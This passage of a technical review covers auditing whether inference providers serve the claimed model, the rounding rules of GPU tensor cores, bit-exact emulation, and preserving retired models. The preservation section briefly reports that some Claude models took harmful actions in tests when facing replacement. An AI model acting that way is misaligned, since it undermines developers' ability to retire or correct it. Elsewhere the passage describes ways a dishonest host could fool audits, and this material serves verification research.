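|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit floating-point KV cache | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The paper's headline figure of more than 0.999 within 300 tokens for 4-bit weights was calculated without a limit on false alarms. The auditor missed the small change in temperature because chips that ran the model faithfully differed from one another just as much. When the auditor used the same type of chip and software as the host, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

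The researchers also simulated a fault that made the sampler choose at random between the two top-ranked tokens 1% of the time. The average margin did not reveal the fault on Qwen3-30B, but counting only the most extreme margins revealed it within 10,000 tokens. An auditor can calculate several such summaries from the same data with little extra work.

These rates depend on which copies count as faithful. For Qwen3-30B, *DiFR* left out runs with HuggingFace's software because their margins were too large, although they used the right weights in BF16. In those runs, 1% of tokens had a margin above 2.26, compared with 1.35 for the 4-bit copy. A threshold loose enough to accept them would probably have accepted the 4-bit copy too. *DiFR* lets the user decide how much difference between implementations is acceptable.

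A seed also makes cheating harder. A host can fool a simpler check, which measures the average probability of its tokens, by running a 4-bit copy at a slightly lower temperature to bring the average back to normal. The replay still detects that copy because its tokens don't match those the seed should produce.

Sampling at temperature zero has no randomness, so an auditor can test any host of an open model without knowing its sampler. In November 2025, researchers tested five hosts of Llama-3.1-8B this way, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens per host. Groq's results were close to those of a BF16 copy, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit format it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference. A large difference shows that a host is running something other than the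 reference, but identifying what it is running takes further investigation.

### Access, cost and the smallest detectable change

The methods differ most in what they require of the host. A variant called Activation-DiFR compares compressed versions of the model's internal vectors and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens, but the host must record those vectors and send them. This variant also can't check the sampler, since a host could calculate correct vectors for text it produced in some other way.

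Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, went in the other direction and used nothing but single output tokens. They look for prompts on which two first tokens are nearly tied, the same ties that make greedy answers differ between chips. If the logits differ by $g$ and the temperature is $T$, the leading token wins against the other with probability

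$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}.$$

One test for changes to an endpoint sends it the same questions on different days and checks whether the mix of answers has changed. The questions are ones where two tokens are nearly tied as the first choice, and the test uses the lowest temperature because that makes small changes easier to detect. When two tokens are exactly tied, each is chosen half the time. If a change to the model then moves their scores 0.01 apart, the higher-scoring token is chosen 50.2% of the time at a temperature of 1, but 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.01. Chauvin and colleagues tried the test on 131 endpoints, and it costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that use only text. It needs no trusted copy of the model, so it can show that an endpoint has changed but not whether it was faithful to the original model to begin with. A new software version or type of chip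 could also produce a positive result.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Size of one test | Small changes it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text from the host and from a trusted copy | About 250 short texts, under $1 per task | 8-bit weights, on some models |
| Moonshot AI's first verifier | Text from the host and the official service | 4,000 requests | A few points of $F_1$; format errors |
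| Chauvin and colleagues | Text from the host, now and earlier | Single tokens; up to 1,500 requests to set up on most endpoints | Slight changes over time, harmless ones included |
| *DiFR*, replayed tokens | Weights, and the seed or temperature zero | 300 to 10,000 tokens | 8-bit KV cache |
| *DiFR*, internal vectors | Weights and the host's cooperation | 2 to 16 tokens | 8-bit KV cache |

The last column depends heavily on the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reused the texts that Gao and colleagues published and trained a simple classifier on short runs of letters. The classifier separated 4-bit from 16-bit copies of Llama-3-70B perfectly, but did no better than guessing for Llama-3-8B.

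The main expense in checking a host is running a trusted copy of the model, which some customers can't afford. Ten thousand tokens from a host cost a few cents, but replaying them on a trusted copy of Kimi K2 takes a server with many GPUs. One auditor could do this for many customers, or buy reference answers from the developer's own service, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes.

### Behaviours too rare to sample

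All these methods work best on changes that affect nearly every answer a little. A behaviour that shows up once in 10,000 answers is much harder to find. If each answer has a chance $p$ of showing it, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ answers is $1-(1-p)^n$. For that to reach 95%,

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

which is about 30,000 answers when $p$ is 1 in 10,000. The 250 texts of a typical test by Gao and colleagues' method would include such a case 2.5% of the time, and Moonshot AI's 4,000 requests 33% of the time. Even then, somebody would have to notice it, because one strange text hardly moves an average.

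Comparing two copies takes far more answers. If one copy shows the behaviour in 1 of every 10,000 answers and the other in 2 of every 10,000, an auditor needs roughly 235,000 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Replay helps if the cause of the rare behaviour also affects ordinary answers. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changes the logits at every position, so a few hundred tokens are enough to detect it, even if none of them is harmful. But the margins don't show which rare behaviours have become more common. In Kaya's experiments, errors of the same size made refusals more common in some cases and less common in others. If a fault occurs only with certain prompts, replaying other prompts won't reveal it.

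An auditor who knows which behaviour to look for can choose prompts that provoke it. If the behaviour appears in one of every hundred answers to such prompts, the auditor can expect to see it at least once in 300 answers. Moonshot AI uses long mathematics problems to expose cache faults. This only works for failures somebody has already thought of, and the rate on the chosen prompts doesn't reveal the rate in normal use.

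Intermittent faults, such as Anthropic's misrouted requests, are also hard to see in an average, so Wu and colleagues report the worst runs as well as the typical ones. They had hosts of DeepSeek models write passages of 500 tokens, 20 times each, and used a trusted copy to measure how far each passage's improbability departed from the expected level. Neither the average departure nor the worst runs were closely related to scores on hard science questions. On long command-line tasks, however, hosts whose worst runs departed sharply from the expected level did worse as the model's exposure to the task increased. The study covered only seven services, so this pattern is not yet established, but it is a reason to test long tasks separately.

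A dishonest host can also treat tests differently from other traffic. If the test prompts are public, the host can keep a list of them and send only those to a faithful copy. Moonshot AI published half of its 4,000 requests, and a host could learn to recognise the rest over time. A host could also defeat the replay at temperature zero by using the faithful copy only for requests at that setting. Replaying customers' normal traffic would prevent this, but only if hosts accept seeds and disclose how their samplers work. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate what share of requests a reseller passes to a substitute model, which works only if the reseller treats the test requests like everyone else's.

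Bit-for-bit checks such as those Cankaya proposes allow no rounding differences, but an auditor who checks only a sample of answers can still miss rare alterations. If a host alters one answer in 10,000, the auditor has to recompute about 30,000 randomly chosen answers for a 95% chance of catching an altered one.

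## Making different chips give identical results

Software can fix the order in which a kernel adds up groups of terms, but it can't change how a tensor core adds the terms within a group. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, tested eleven NVIDIA products, from the V100 of 2017 to the recent B200, and found that a single matrix instruction can give different results on different generations, even with the same 16-bit inputs. Otherwise identical kernels can therefore give different results on two generations.

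There are two main ways to make different chips give identical results. One is emulation, which reproduces the original chip's arithmetic in software. The other is to choose, before the model is deployed, arithmetic that every chip can do in the same way.

### Inside a tensor core

For each number in its output, a tensor core calculates

$$d = c + p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_N,$$

where each $p$ is the product of an input and a weight, and the accumulator $c$ is the running total so far. An ordinary processor rounds after every addition. A tensor core adds the whole group at once and brings the total back to a standard format only at the end, which takes less circuitry. To add numbers of very different sizes, it has to line up their binary points, and it has a limited number of bits to do this in.

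On the A100, with 16-bit inputs, a group consists of eight products and the accumulator. The chip adds them in five steps:

1. It multiplies each input by its weight exactly.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the nine terms.
3. It shifts the other terms to line up with that one, in a window of 26 bits, two before the binary point and 24 after it. It cuts off any bits that fall outside the window, without rounding.
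4. It adds the nine terms as whole numbers. The total can be larger than any single term, so it may take up to 30 bits.
5. It converts the total to FP32 and cuts off everything after the 23rd fraction bit.

A sum of sixteen products takes two rounds of this, and the result of the first round is the accumulator of the second.

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that adds 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. FP16 stores 0.001 as about 0.0010004, so the exact total is 0.0020008. The largest term lies between 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶, so the last bit of the A100's window is worth 2⁻⁹, or 0.00195. Both small terms are below that, so the chip drops them and returns 0. The H100's window has one more fraction bit, worth 0.00098, so the chip rounds each small term down to that value and returns 0.00195.

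The same sum gives three different results across six types of chip. The last column of the table follows from two sets of rules. Khattak and Mikaitis found the rules for NVIDIA's chips, and Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) found those for AMD's equivalent units in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*.

| Chip | Products added at once, FP16 | Fraction bits kept while adding | Final conversion to FP32 | Result |
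|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | 23 | Cuts off | 0 |
| NVIDIA A100, L40S | 8 | 24 | Cuts off | 0 |
| NVIDIA H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | Cuts off | 0.00195 |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | All | Rounds to nearest | 0.00200 |
| AMD MI250 | 4, in pairs | 23, rounded after each addition | Rounds to nearest | 0 |
| AMD MI300X | 8, then the accumulator | 24 for the products | Rounds to nearest | 0 |

Badash and colleagues report 0 for the L40S, as in the table, but 0.0020 for the A100. Their own rules for the A100 give 0, and 0.0020 fits the H100, so they probably named the wrong chip.

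The size of the group matters even when every term fits in the window. Suppose the first of sixteen products is 1, the second and ninth are both 2⁻²⁴, and the rest are zero. The A100 adds the first eight and gets 1 + 2⁻²⁴, which FP32 can't represent, so it truncates the total to 1. It then adds the other eight to that total and truncates again, so the result is still 1. The H100 adds all sixteen together, so the two small products sum to 2⁻²³ and the result is 1 + 2⁻²³, which FP32 can represent.

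AMD has changed its design with each generation. The MI100 adds its products exactly and rounds once, while the MI250 adds them in pairs and rounds after each addition. The MI300X truncates the products much as the A100 does, but it adds the accumulator afterwards and rounds some intermediate values down. Rounding down makes a positive number smaller in size and a negative one larger, so reversing the sign of every term can change the size of the result.

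Chips also differ in how they treat very small numbers. The MI250 treats FP16 inputs smaller than about 0.00006 as zero, while the other chips in the table use inputs as small as about 0.00000006. A model with many tiny FP16 weights could lose some of them on the MI250 alone. NVIDIA generations differ in this respect only for numbers around 10⁻⁴⁰. The window normally moves down with the largest term, but if the accumulator is zero, it stops at an exponent of −132 on the A100 and −133 on the H100.

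Cankaya found that a Qwen model gave different results on the A100, A40 and L40S, but Khattak and Mikaitis found that the matrix units in these chips follow the same rules for 16-bit inputs. The differences must therefore come from something else, most likely the library's choice of kernel. The H100 and B200 also follow the same 16-bit rules as each other, so a kernel with a fixed order of addition could give the same matrix products on both. This isn't true for FP8 inputs, because the H100's own FP8 circuits keep only 13 fraction bits and the B200's keep 25.

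### Working out the rules from outside

Chip makers document very little of this, so researchers work it out by feeding a chip inputs for which each possible design would give a different answer. To measure the window, Badash and colleagues made a tensor core add 1, −1 and a small power of two. The 1 and −1 cancel, so the result is the small term if it fits in the window and zero if it doesn't. On the A100, the smallest term that gave a nonzero result was 2⁻²⁴.

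Badash and colleagues used a similar method to find out which terms the chip adds together. They picked some of the seventeen terms (sixteen products and the accumulator), gave them values of about a million that cancelled out, and set the rest to about a millionth. They then repeated the calculation with the chosen terms set to zero, and did this for every possible selection. If the chip adds the chosen terms separately first, they cancel before the small ones are added, and the two results agree. Otherwise the large terms push the small ones out of the window, and the results differ. On the A100, the results agreed only when the chosen terms were the accumulator and the first eight products. On the H100, all seventeen terms go into a single sum.

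Tests like these can only find features that somebody has thought of. Khattak and Mikaitis therefore wrote a software model of each tensor core, ran it and the real chip on the same random inputs, and investigated every mismatch. They used ten million random inputs for each of several number ranges in each format, plus 100 million in an extended BF16 test. Their final models matched the chips in every bit.

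Tests with the random inputs showed that two equal products can behave differently. On the V100, adding 2⁻²³ twice to 1.5 × 1.5 gives 2.25 + 2⁻²², but adding it twice to 1 × 2.25 gives 2.25. As an input, 2.25 is represented as 1.125 × 2¹, so its exponent is 1. When the chip calculates 2.25 from 1.5 × 1.5, it leaves the exponent at 0 and uses the spare bit in front of the binary point. The window then extends one bit lower, which keeps the small terms. A model with the right group sizes and window widths but without this feature failed on 22.5% of random FP16 inputs for the V100, 15.5% for the A100 and 13% for the H100.

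The rule for numbers around 10⁻⁴⁰ was discovered only after a user reported a mismatch on GitHub. Without this rule, the model of the A100 failed on 0.006% of random inputs in one range of very small numbers and on none in another. A large random test can therefore miss a rule if its inputs are in the wrong range.

For AMD's chips, Khattak and colleagues calculated how much a test without mismatches shows. If a model passes $N$ random tests, then with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ its true failure rate on such inputs is below about

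$$\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N}.$$

Their model of the MI300X needed four revisions, the last after a single mismatch in 1.25 million FP16 tests. The final version passed ten million tests for each 16-bit format. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.4 per million sums. A language model with 4 billion weights adds up about 250 million groups of sixteen products for every token, so a failure rate just below the bound would mean about 350 wrong sums per token. The real rate is probably far lower, because the random tests cover extreme values that a language model should rarely produce. Comparing results on a running language model would give more direct evidence.

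Another simulator, MMA-Sim, covers both companies' chips. Khattak and colleagues compared their results with it and found that the MMA-Sim paper gives 31 fraction bits for one step on the MI300X, where they measured 32. MMA-Sim's published code also uses 32 and agrees with their findings. This agreement is good evidence but not fully independent, because Khattak and colleagues started partly from the features MMA-Sim had reported. They also criticise the MMA-Sim paper for not publishing the test inputs behind its rules.

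Badash and colleagues tested their Hawkeye simulators on 100,000 random products of 16-by-16 matrices, and every result matched the hardware. They did not build the simulators into a working model, which would also require reproducing exponentials, square roots and the exact behaviour of each kernel.

### Emulating a whole model

Cankaya's emulator, published in June 2026, covers these remaining parts. It runs entirely on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit that a GPU would produce at each stage of Qwen3-4B. It starts from the tensor-core rules in MMA-Sim and in Khattak and Mikaitis's work, and carries out each group of additions in whole numbers, as the chip does.

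The chip's fast circuits for exponentials, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots are easier to copy than its matrix units, called tensor cores. Each circuit takes a single 32-bit number, so there are only about 4.3 billion possible inputs. Cankaya ran them all through the hardware and saved the results. The table for exponentials takes up 4 gigabytes, and with it the emulator no longer needs the GPU. Nobody could do the same for a tensor core, because even a sum of sixteen products of 8-bit numbers has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs.

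The emulator must also add numbers in the same order as each kernel. The accumulator's current size partly determines where the window sits, so adding the same groups in a different order can cut off different bits. The emulator must also round to BF16 wherever the GPU stores a result in memory in that format. For RMSNorm, it copies the order in which PyTorch adds the squares, which varies between PyTorch versions. It also multiplies by a reciprocal where the source code divides, because NVIDIA's compiler makes that substitution.

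Attention was the most complicated part. FlashAttention-2, a widely used attention kernel, works through the text in blocks and keeps a running maximum $m$ of the scores and a running total $\ell$ of their exponentials. For each new block it calculates

$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \ell_{\text{old}} \times 2^{\,m_{\text{old}} - m_{\text{new}}} + \sum_j 2^{\,s_j - m_{\text{new}}},$$

where $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ in the block. The compiler merges the multiplication with the first addition, so the chip rounds once where the source code suggests it would round twice. Cankaya had to find this and imitate it. The kernel also adds each block's weighted vectors directly to the total from earlier blocks, so the emulator must carry that total along in exactly the form the chip holds it.

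The work above reproduces kernels from CUTLASS, a matrix library whose order of addition Cankaya could copy. PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed library, and Cankaya found no obvious pattern in which kernels it uses. So he used a cuBLAS function to list the kernel cuBLAS would use for each shape, and matched each kernel to one of four orders of addition. Making this catalogue takes minutes for a given model and type of chip, and hundreds of thousands of shapes fit in a few megabytes.

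### Where the bits match

The emulator matched CUTLASS exactly in every test. It reproduced every intermediate number in the feed-forward part of a layer on the A100, L40, L40S and H100, in tests with up to 8,000 tokens. In the attention part, it matched all 71 million numbers compared on an A100 with a text of 4,000 tokens. Cankaya also ran the whole model, from the token lookup through all 36 layers to the logits, and found no differences, but tested this only on the A100 with texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

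Reproducing CUTLASS is not always enough to reproduce what PyTorch does. On an L40 with 256 tokens, CUTLASS and PyTorch differed on 71% of the numbers from one matrix multiplication, typically by one or two units in the last place. With the catalogue, the emulator also matched cuBLAS on the A100 and L40S at every length tested from 100 to 4,000 tokens, and on the H100 from 250 tokens up. At 100 tokens on the H100, 37.9% of the emulator's numbers for one multiplication were wrong, because cuBLAS used a kernel from a proprietary family called nvjet and Cankaya had not worked out the order in which that kernel adds numbers. He expects the methods used on tensor cores would reveal that order.

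All the published tests process a text of at least 32 tokens in one pass. Generating an answer token by token uses smaller matrices, which may require different kernels. Cankaya doesn't report testing the emulator in that mode, so the results show that it can reproduce a GPU's calculations for processing a text, but not yet for generating one.

The emulator handles only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, but most of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Cankaya inspected the code that chooses Qwen3's experts and found no operation that the emulator lacks, so an extension looks feasible, but he hasn't built one. The emulator also covers only NVIDIA's chips. It doesn't cover training, because training often uses atomic additions.

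### How slow emulation would be

Cankaya gives cost estimates for auditors, from which one can work out how fast an emulated model would write. He assumes a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, with two operations for each weight. A large AMD server processor can do at most 27 trillion operations a second, of which he expects to use 60%. He adds that emulation probably slows this down at least tenfold. Together these figures give

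$$\frac{27 \times 10^{12} \times 0.6}{10 \times 2 \times 100 \times 10^{9}} \approx 8 \text{ tokens per second}.$$

At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about two minutes and one of 30,000 tokens takes about an hour. These times are lower limits, because the slowdown is at least tenfold and the calculation leaves out the time to read the weights from memory.

The slowdown is also an estimate, and the only relevant measurement is much worse. On an Apple M4 Pro, a desktop and laptop processor, Badash and colleagues' simulators took between 41 and 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, depending on the format and the chip simulated. That is about 3 billion operations a second, roughly 1/500 of the 1.6 trillion in the calculation above. At that speed, one token would take more than a minute from the 100-billion-weight model and about three seconds from a model the size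 of Qwen3-4B. The server processor is far more powerful, and Badash and colleagues describe their code as a baseline to improve on, so a careful implementation should be much faster, but nobody has shown that it would reach eight tokens a second.

Auditors can tolerate slow emulation because they check only a sample of answers and can spread the work over many processors. By Cankaya's figures, checking 3,200 answers a day of 6,000 tokens each would take about thirty processors, including the tenfold slowdown. He concludes that an audit needs "tens to hundreds" of processors. But his heaviest example, 32,000 answers of 100,000 tokens each, would need over 4,500. He gives 275 because he leaves out both the slowdown and the 60% limit.

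### Arithmetic that every chip can reproduce

Emulation is slow because the processor has to reproduce another machine's peculiarities. A developer can avoid emulation by building the model from operations that give the same result everywhere. The IEEE 754 standard already specifies the result of each addition and multiplication to the last bit, so the developer still has to fix the order of these operations and define functions such as exponentials exactly.

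The software library RepDL requires correct rounding and a fixed order of operations so that training and inference give identical bits on different machines, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026). RepOps, from the company Gensyn, also fixes the order of operations in its own kernels.

The main disadvantage is speed. Tensor cores don't follow the standard in 16-bit arithmetic, so a program that must run identically everywhere has to use the GPU's ordinary cores. Badash and colleagues say tensor cores are at least ten times faster for some calculations. Some matrix units have modes that an ordinary processor can reproduce. NVIDIA's tensor cores follow the standard with 64-bit numbers, and AMD's matrix cores add FP32 products one after another with standard rounding. However, both modes are slower than 16-bit formats.

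Whole numbers avoid the problem of order. Lu, Maeder and colleagues (2026), in *EmuGEMM*, point out that multiplying 8-bit integers and adding the products in 32 bits involves no rounding. The largest possible product is 16,384, so a 32-bit total has room for over 130,000 of them, far more than the thousands in a typical sum. Any chip that supports these operations therefore gets the same total in any order. The operations are also fast, and Lu and colleagues reached 1,639 trillion a second, or 83% of the maximum, on NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

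Exact matrix products alone don't make a whole model reproducible. Common 8-bit schemes convert the results back to floating point between layers, where softmax and RMSNorm can round differently on different chips. An integer-only model also needs fixed integer versions of those steps. Because that model is quantized, the developer can't rely on tests of the original.

Integers can also represent more precise numbers. The Ozaki scheme splits each floating-point number into 8-bit slices, multiplies the slices exactly and adds up the results with the right weights. With three slices per number, one matrix product becomes six. Lu and colleagues speed up the scheme for scientific computing, not for reproducibility, but the products should be identical on every chip if all chips split and recombined the numbers in the same way. On Hopper, their version runs up to 1.4 times as fast as NVIDIA's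 library in TF32, a 19-bit format of similar accuracy. However, Yang and colleagues say the Ozaki scheme takes several times the usual work.

Badash and colleagues describe another method, from earlier work, in which a company training a model records how its hardware rounded numbers so that an auditor with different hardware can round them the same way. This requires a lot of storage.

Yang and colleagues' own method, from September 2026, keeps the tensor cores and has the compiler control the order of addition. They describe each matrix multiplication with a short record of everything in the software that affects the bits of the result, such as where the kernel splits the sums and which tensor-core instruction it uses. They worked out these records for cuBLAS's kernels by experiment and wrote open equivalents in Triton, a programming language for GPUs. These matched cuBLAS bit for bit on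 the H100 and on two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, except in cases affected by a bug they had found in cuBLAS. This approach could eventually replace part of Cankaya's catalogue, since an open kernel with a known order of addition is easier to emulate than a closed one.

For other long sums, such as the one in RMSNorm, Yang and colleagues made the compiler add the numbers in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on. A sum of 1,024 numbers takes ten rounds, and the additions within a round can happen at the same time, so fixing the order needn't make the sum slower. Of 27 kernels tested on the GB300 and H100, 19 ran within 10% of their speed without a fixed order, and five were faster. They also wrote a checker that compares two compiled kernels and confirms when they must give the same bits. It works on code for NVIDIA's or AMD's chips, though for some kinds of kernel it fails to detect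 that two versions agree.

None of this changes how tensor cores do arithmetic. Tests by Khattak and Mikaitis show that those in recent NVIDIA chips cut off bits before adding products. Yang and colleagues assume instead that an instruction adds its products exactly and rounds once, and their measurements on recent NVIDIA chips are consistent with that. This simplification is harmless when two kernels use the same instruction on chips with the same arithmetic rules. It would be wrong when comparing an A100 with an H100, whose tensor cores can return different results even when the software follows the same order.

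### What has to be ready before deployment

The methods differ in how much a developer has to decide before anyone uses the model.

| Method | Effect on the model in service | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation | None; it runs at full speed on ordinary kernels | A record of the chip, software versions, division of the work and number of requests in each pass |
| Standard floating-point operations in a fixed order | Slower, because it can't use 16-bit tensor cores | Portable kernels for every operation, and tests of the model running on them |
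| Integer-only arithmetic | Fast, but the model is a quantized one | Integer versions of every step, and new tests of the model's behaviour |
| Order fixed by the compiler | Close to normal speed in most kernels tested | Kernels compiled with a known order, and chips with the same tensor-core rules |

Emulation requires the least at the start, because someone can write the emulator years after the model goes into service. But it depends on records that operators don't normally keep, particularly the number of requests in each pass. It also depends on measurements that only the original hardware can provide: the tables for exponentials, the tensor-core tests and the catalogue of kernel choices. Researchers can make most of these once for each type of chip, but they need a working chip of that type.

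A portable arithmetic, by contrast, needs no measurements of any particular chip, and later machines can run its operations at full speed. But the developer has to adopt it before testing the model. Switching a model that is already in service changes the exact bits it computes, just as moving it to a new chip would, and some answers will change as a result.

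## Keeping a retired model runnable for decades

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives several reasons. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Some users value a particular model, researchers want to study old ones, and models might conceivably have interests of their own. Anthropic also interviews each model at retirement and stores the transcripts with the weights.

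The commitment does not mention the inference stack. *Model weight preservation*, an essay about the promise, assumes in a footnote that "weights" also covers the architecture and inference code. That is a reasonable guess, since the weights are useless without the architecture, but Anthropic hasn't said so. Even this reading doesn't include the chips the model runs on.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) adds that Anthropic might delete weights in extreme cases, for example if the law required it, and that it will try to find a way to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist. The essay argues for a further exception for stored models that turn out to be very dangerous, because someone could steal the weights. A promise that allows for deletion on safety grounds may therefore be wiser and easier to believe.

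Storing a model's weights is cheap compared with keeping the model in service. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Each model needs chips available to handle requests, and code that engineers must maintain as the surrounding software changes.

Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it on claude.ai for all paying users and offered access through its programming interface (API) on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company makes no such commitment for its other models. The weights of Opus 3 may be unchanged, but the software that runs them has changed. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic rolled back the sampler for Opus 3 and other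 models because of the compiler fault. The model's outputs in later years will depend on the hardware and software in use at the time, as well as on the old weights.

OpenAI has mostly withdrawn old models from one product at a time. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it in the API, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In May, OpenAI announced in its *Model release notes* that it would remove GPT-4.5 and o3 from ChatGPT that summer, with no change to the API. Continued API access is not a promise to keep the weights after that access ends. Anyone can store a copy of an open model, such as Meta's Llama or Moonshot AI's Kimi, so its preservation does not depend on the developer.

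### What libraries learned about old software

Libraries and archives have worked on a similar problem for decades. A digital document is a string of bits that needs a program to interpret it, and the program needs an operating system and a machine. *Migration*, a discussion paper from a preservation project called CAMiLEON, distinguishes copying the bits reliably from converting them to another format, two tasks that people often confuse. For a model, reliable copying is routine. An archive copies the weight files to new storage every few years, using hashes to detect damage and error-correcting codes to repair it. Keeping a system that can run them is harder.

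Rothenberg (1999) compared the main options in *Avoiding Technological Quicksand*. Most institutions relied on migration, which means converting a document to a current format whenever the old one becomes obsolete. Rothenberg objected that every conversion requires new work and can lose or corrupt something, and that nobody can predict when the next will be necessary. A rarely used document may miss a conversion because of the cost, and the software that could read it may be gone by the next one. He compared repeated conversion to translating Homer into modern English through every language spoken in between.

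Rothenberg preferred emulation, in which a future computer imitates the old machine. The archive keeps the original document, the program that reads it and the operating system. Because nobody knows what future computers will be like, the archive also stores a specification of the old machine, from which later engineers can write the emulator. One specification serves every document that depends on that type of machine.

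Keeping the old machines would not work for long. Rothenberg points out that computer chips decay even in storage, because the metal in their wiring migrates and the added atoms that make silicon a semiconductor diffuse away. He saw only two limited uses for a museum of old computers: rescuing data from old disks and tapes, and checking that emulators behave correctly.

The archivist David Bearman thought Rothenberg wanted to preserve the wrong thing. *Reality and Chimeras in the Preservation of Electronic Records* (Bearman, 1999) gives the example of an employer's personnel system. Someone who emulates the whole system fifty years later can produce documents that look like payslips, but these are not evidence of what the employer paid. An archive needs the actual inputs and outputs, recorded at the time, to show that. Bearman also considered proprietary software and hardware an absolute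 barrier to emulation, and regarded migration as the only strategy that had worked by then.

Both methods have since improved. *An Overview of Emulation as a Preservation Method* (Kaltman, Schwaid-Lindner and colleagues, 2025) describes emulation as a growing practice in libraries, archives and museums, so Bearman was too pessimistic about it. In *Migration on request, a practical technique for preservation*, Mellor, Wheatley and Sergeant (2002) changed migration so that each conversion starts from the original file and an error in one can't carry over into the next. CLOCKSS, an archive of scholarly publications, has a similar procedure for formats that browsers can no longer display. It produces a converted copy for readers and continues to preserve the original.

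### Porting a model and emulating its chip

Bearman's argument holds for some uses of an old model. A hospital that must show what output a doctor received from a model in 2026 needs the stored prompt and output, which are better evidence than any later rerun. But he exempted records that are themselves executable code, and a model is more like those, because people keep it to ask it new questions.

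To migrate, or port, a model, engineers load its archived weights into new software that runs natively on a new chip. The ported model runs at full speed and, if the software is correct, should behave much like the original, although many of the texts it generates will differ from the original's.

Rothenberg's objections to migration apply less strongly to language models. A language model repeats a short list of operations in every layer, so engineers can write the program from scratch using a good description, even if nobody has ported the model for thirty years. With an old word processor, they might need a working version from the previous decade.

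Particle physicists already have some experience with this, because they publish trained models along with their analyses, and other physicists want to rerun them later. These models are generally far smaller than language models. *Les Houches guide to reusable ML models in LHC analyses* (Araz, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) lists the stability of a model's behaviour in different environments and over long periods as a practical problem. *Machine-learning preservation from ATLAS' view* (Procter, 2025) discusses how hard it is to rerun such analyses years after publication, partly because the software they depend on keeps changing. The developers of a tool that converts models to ONNX, a common exchange format, had not shown that a real physics model gave equivalent results after conversion, and a referee at SciPost, which publishes physics papers, wanted them to do so.

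An emulator has to compute the same bits as the original chip, which makes it much slower. Bearman's worry about proprietary designs is justified here, because researchers have measured the rounding rules of many NVIDIA and AMD chips, but not those of Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which Anthropic also uses. Building an exact emulator for these requires getting the rules from the makers or measuring them while working chips still exist.

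Cankaya's emulator also rewrote the model's operations one by one, which meant finding out the order in which each kernel adds numbers. Rothenberg had in mind an emulator of the entire chip, which could run the original compiled kernels that already contain that order. This would solve the problem of closed kernels, but it would require a complete description of the chip's instructions as well as its arithmetic.

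An archive could use a fast port for everyday work and a slow emulator to check it. For kinds of questions that the original model has no recorded answers to, engineers could compare the port's answers with the emulator's. The optimistic estimate for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token is eight tokens a second on each processor. At that speed, ten processors could produce 1,000 emulated answers of 1,000 tokens each in about three and a half hours. Even at a hundredth of that speed, the job would take about two weeks, which is acceptable for a test that happens once per port.

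### What the archive has to hold

An Inside Higher Ed article on preserving AI raises the question of whether archives need emulation as well as unchanged copies of a model's files. The answer depends on how closely later copies must match the original, since a port that only has to behave similarly needs fewer records than an exact reproduction.

| What to keep | Needed for a similar port | Needed for identical bits |
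|---|---|---|
| Weights in the format the service used, with hashes | Yes | Yes |
| Description of the architecture, and the inference code | Yes | Yes |
| Tokenizer and prompt template | Yes | Yes |
| Sampler code and settings | Yes | Yes, with the random seeds |
| System prompt and tool descriptions, with dates | Yes | Yes |
| Reference prompts with recorded outputs | Yes, to test the port | Yes, to test the emulator |
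| Type of chip, with measurements of its arithmetic | No | Yes |
| Versions of drivers, compiler and libraries, and the compiled kernels | No | Yes |
| Division of the model among chips | No | Yes |
| Number of requests in each pass | No | Yes, unless the kernels are batch-invariant |

A company may train a model in BF16 and serve it in 8 or 4 bits. An archive with only the BF16 weights then holds a different model from the one people used, and Kaya's experiments show that the two may refuse different requests. A company that serves one model on several kinds of chip has no single set of original bits, so the archivist has to choose one configuration as the reference and keep its records.

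The system prompt is the instruction that the operator puts before every conversation. Leaving it out could change a model's behaviour more than any rounding error. In April 2026, a single added instruction made Claude Code measurably worse.

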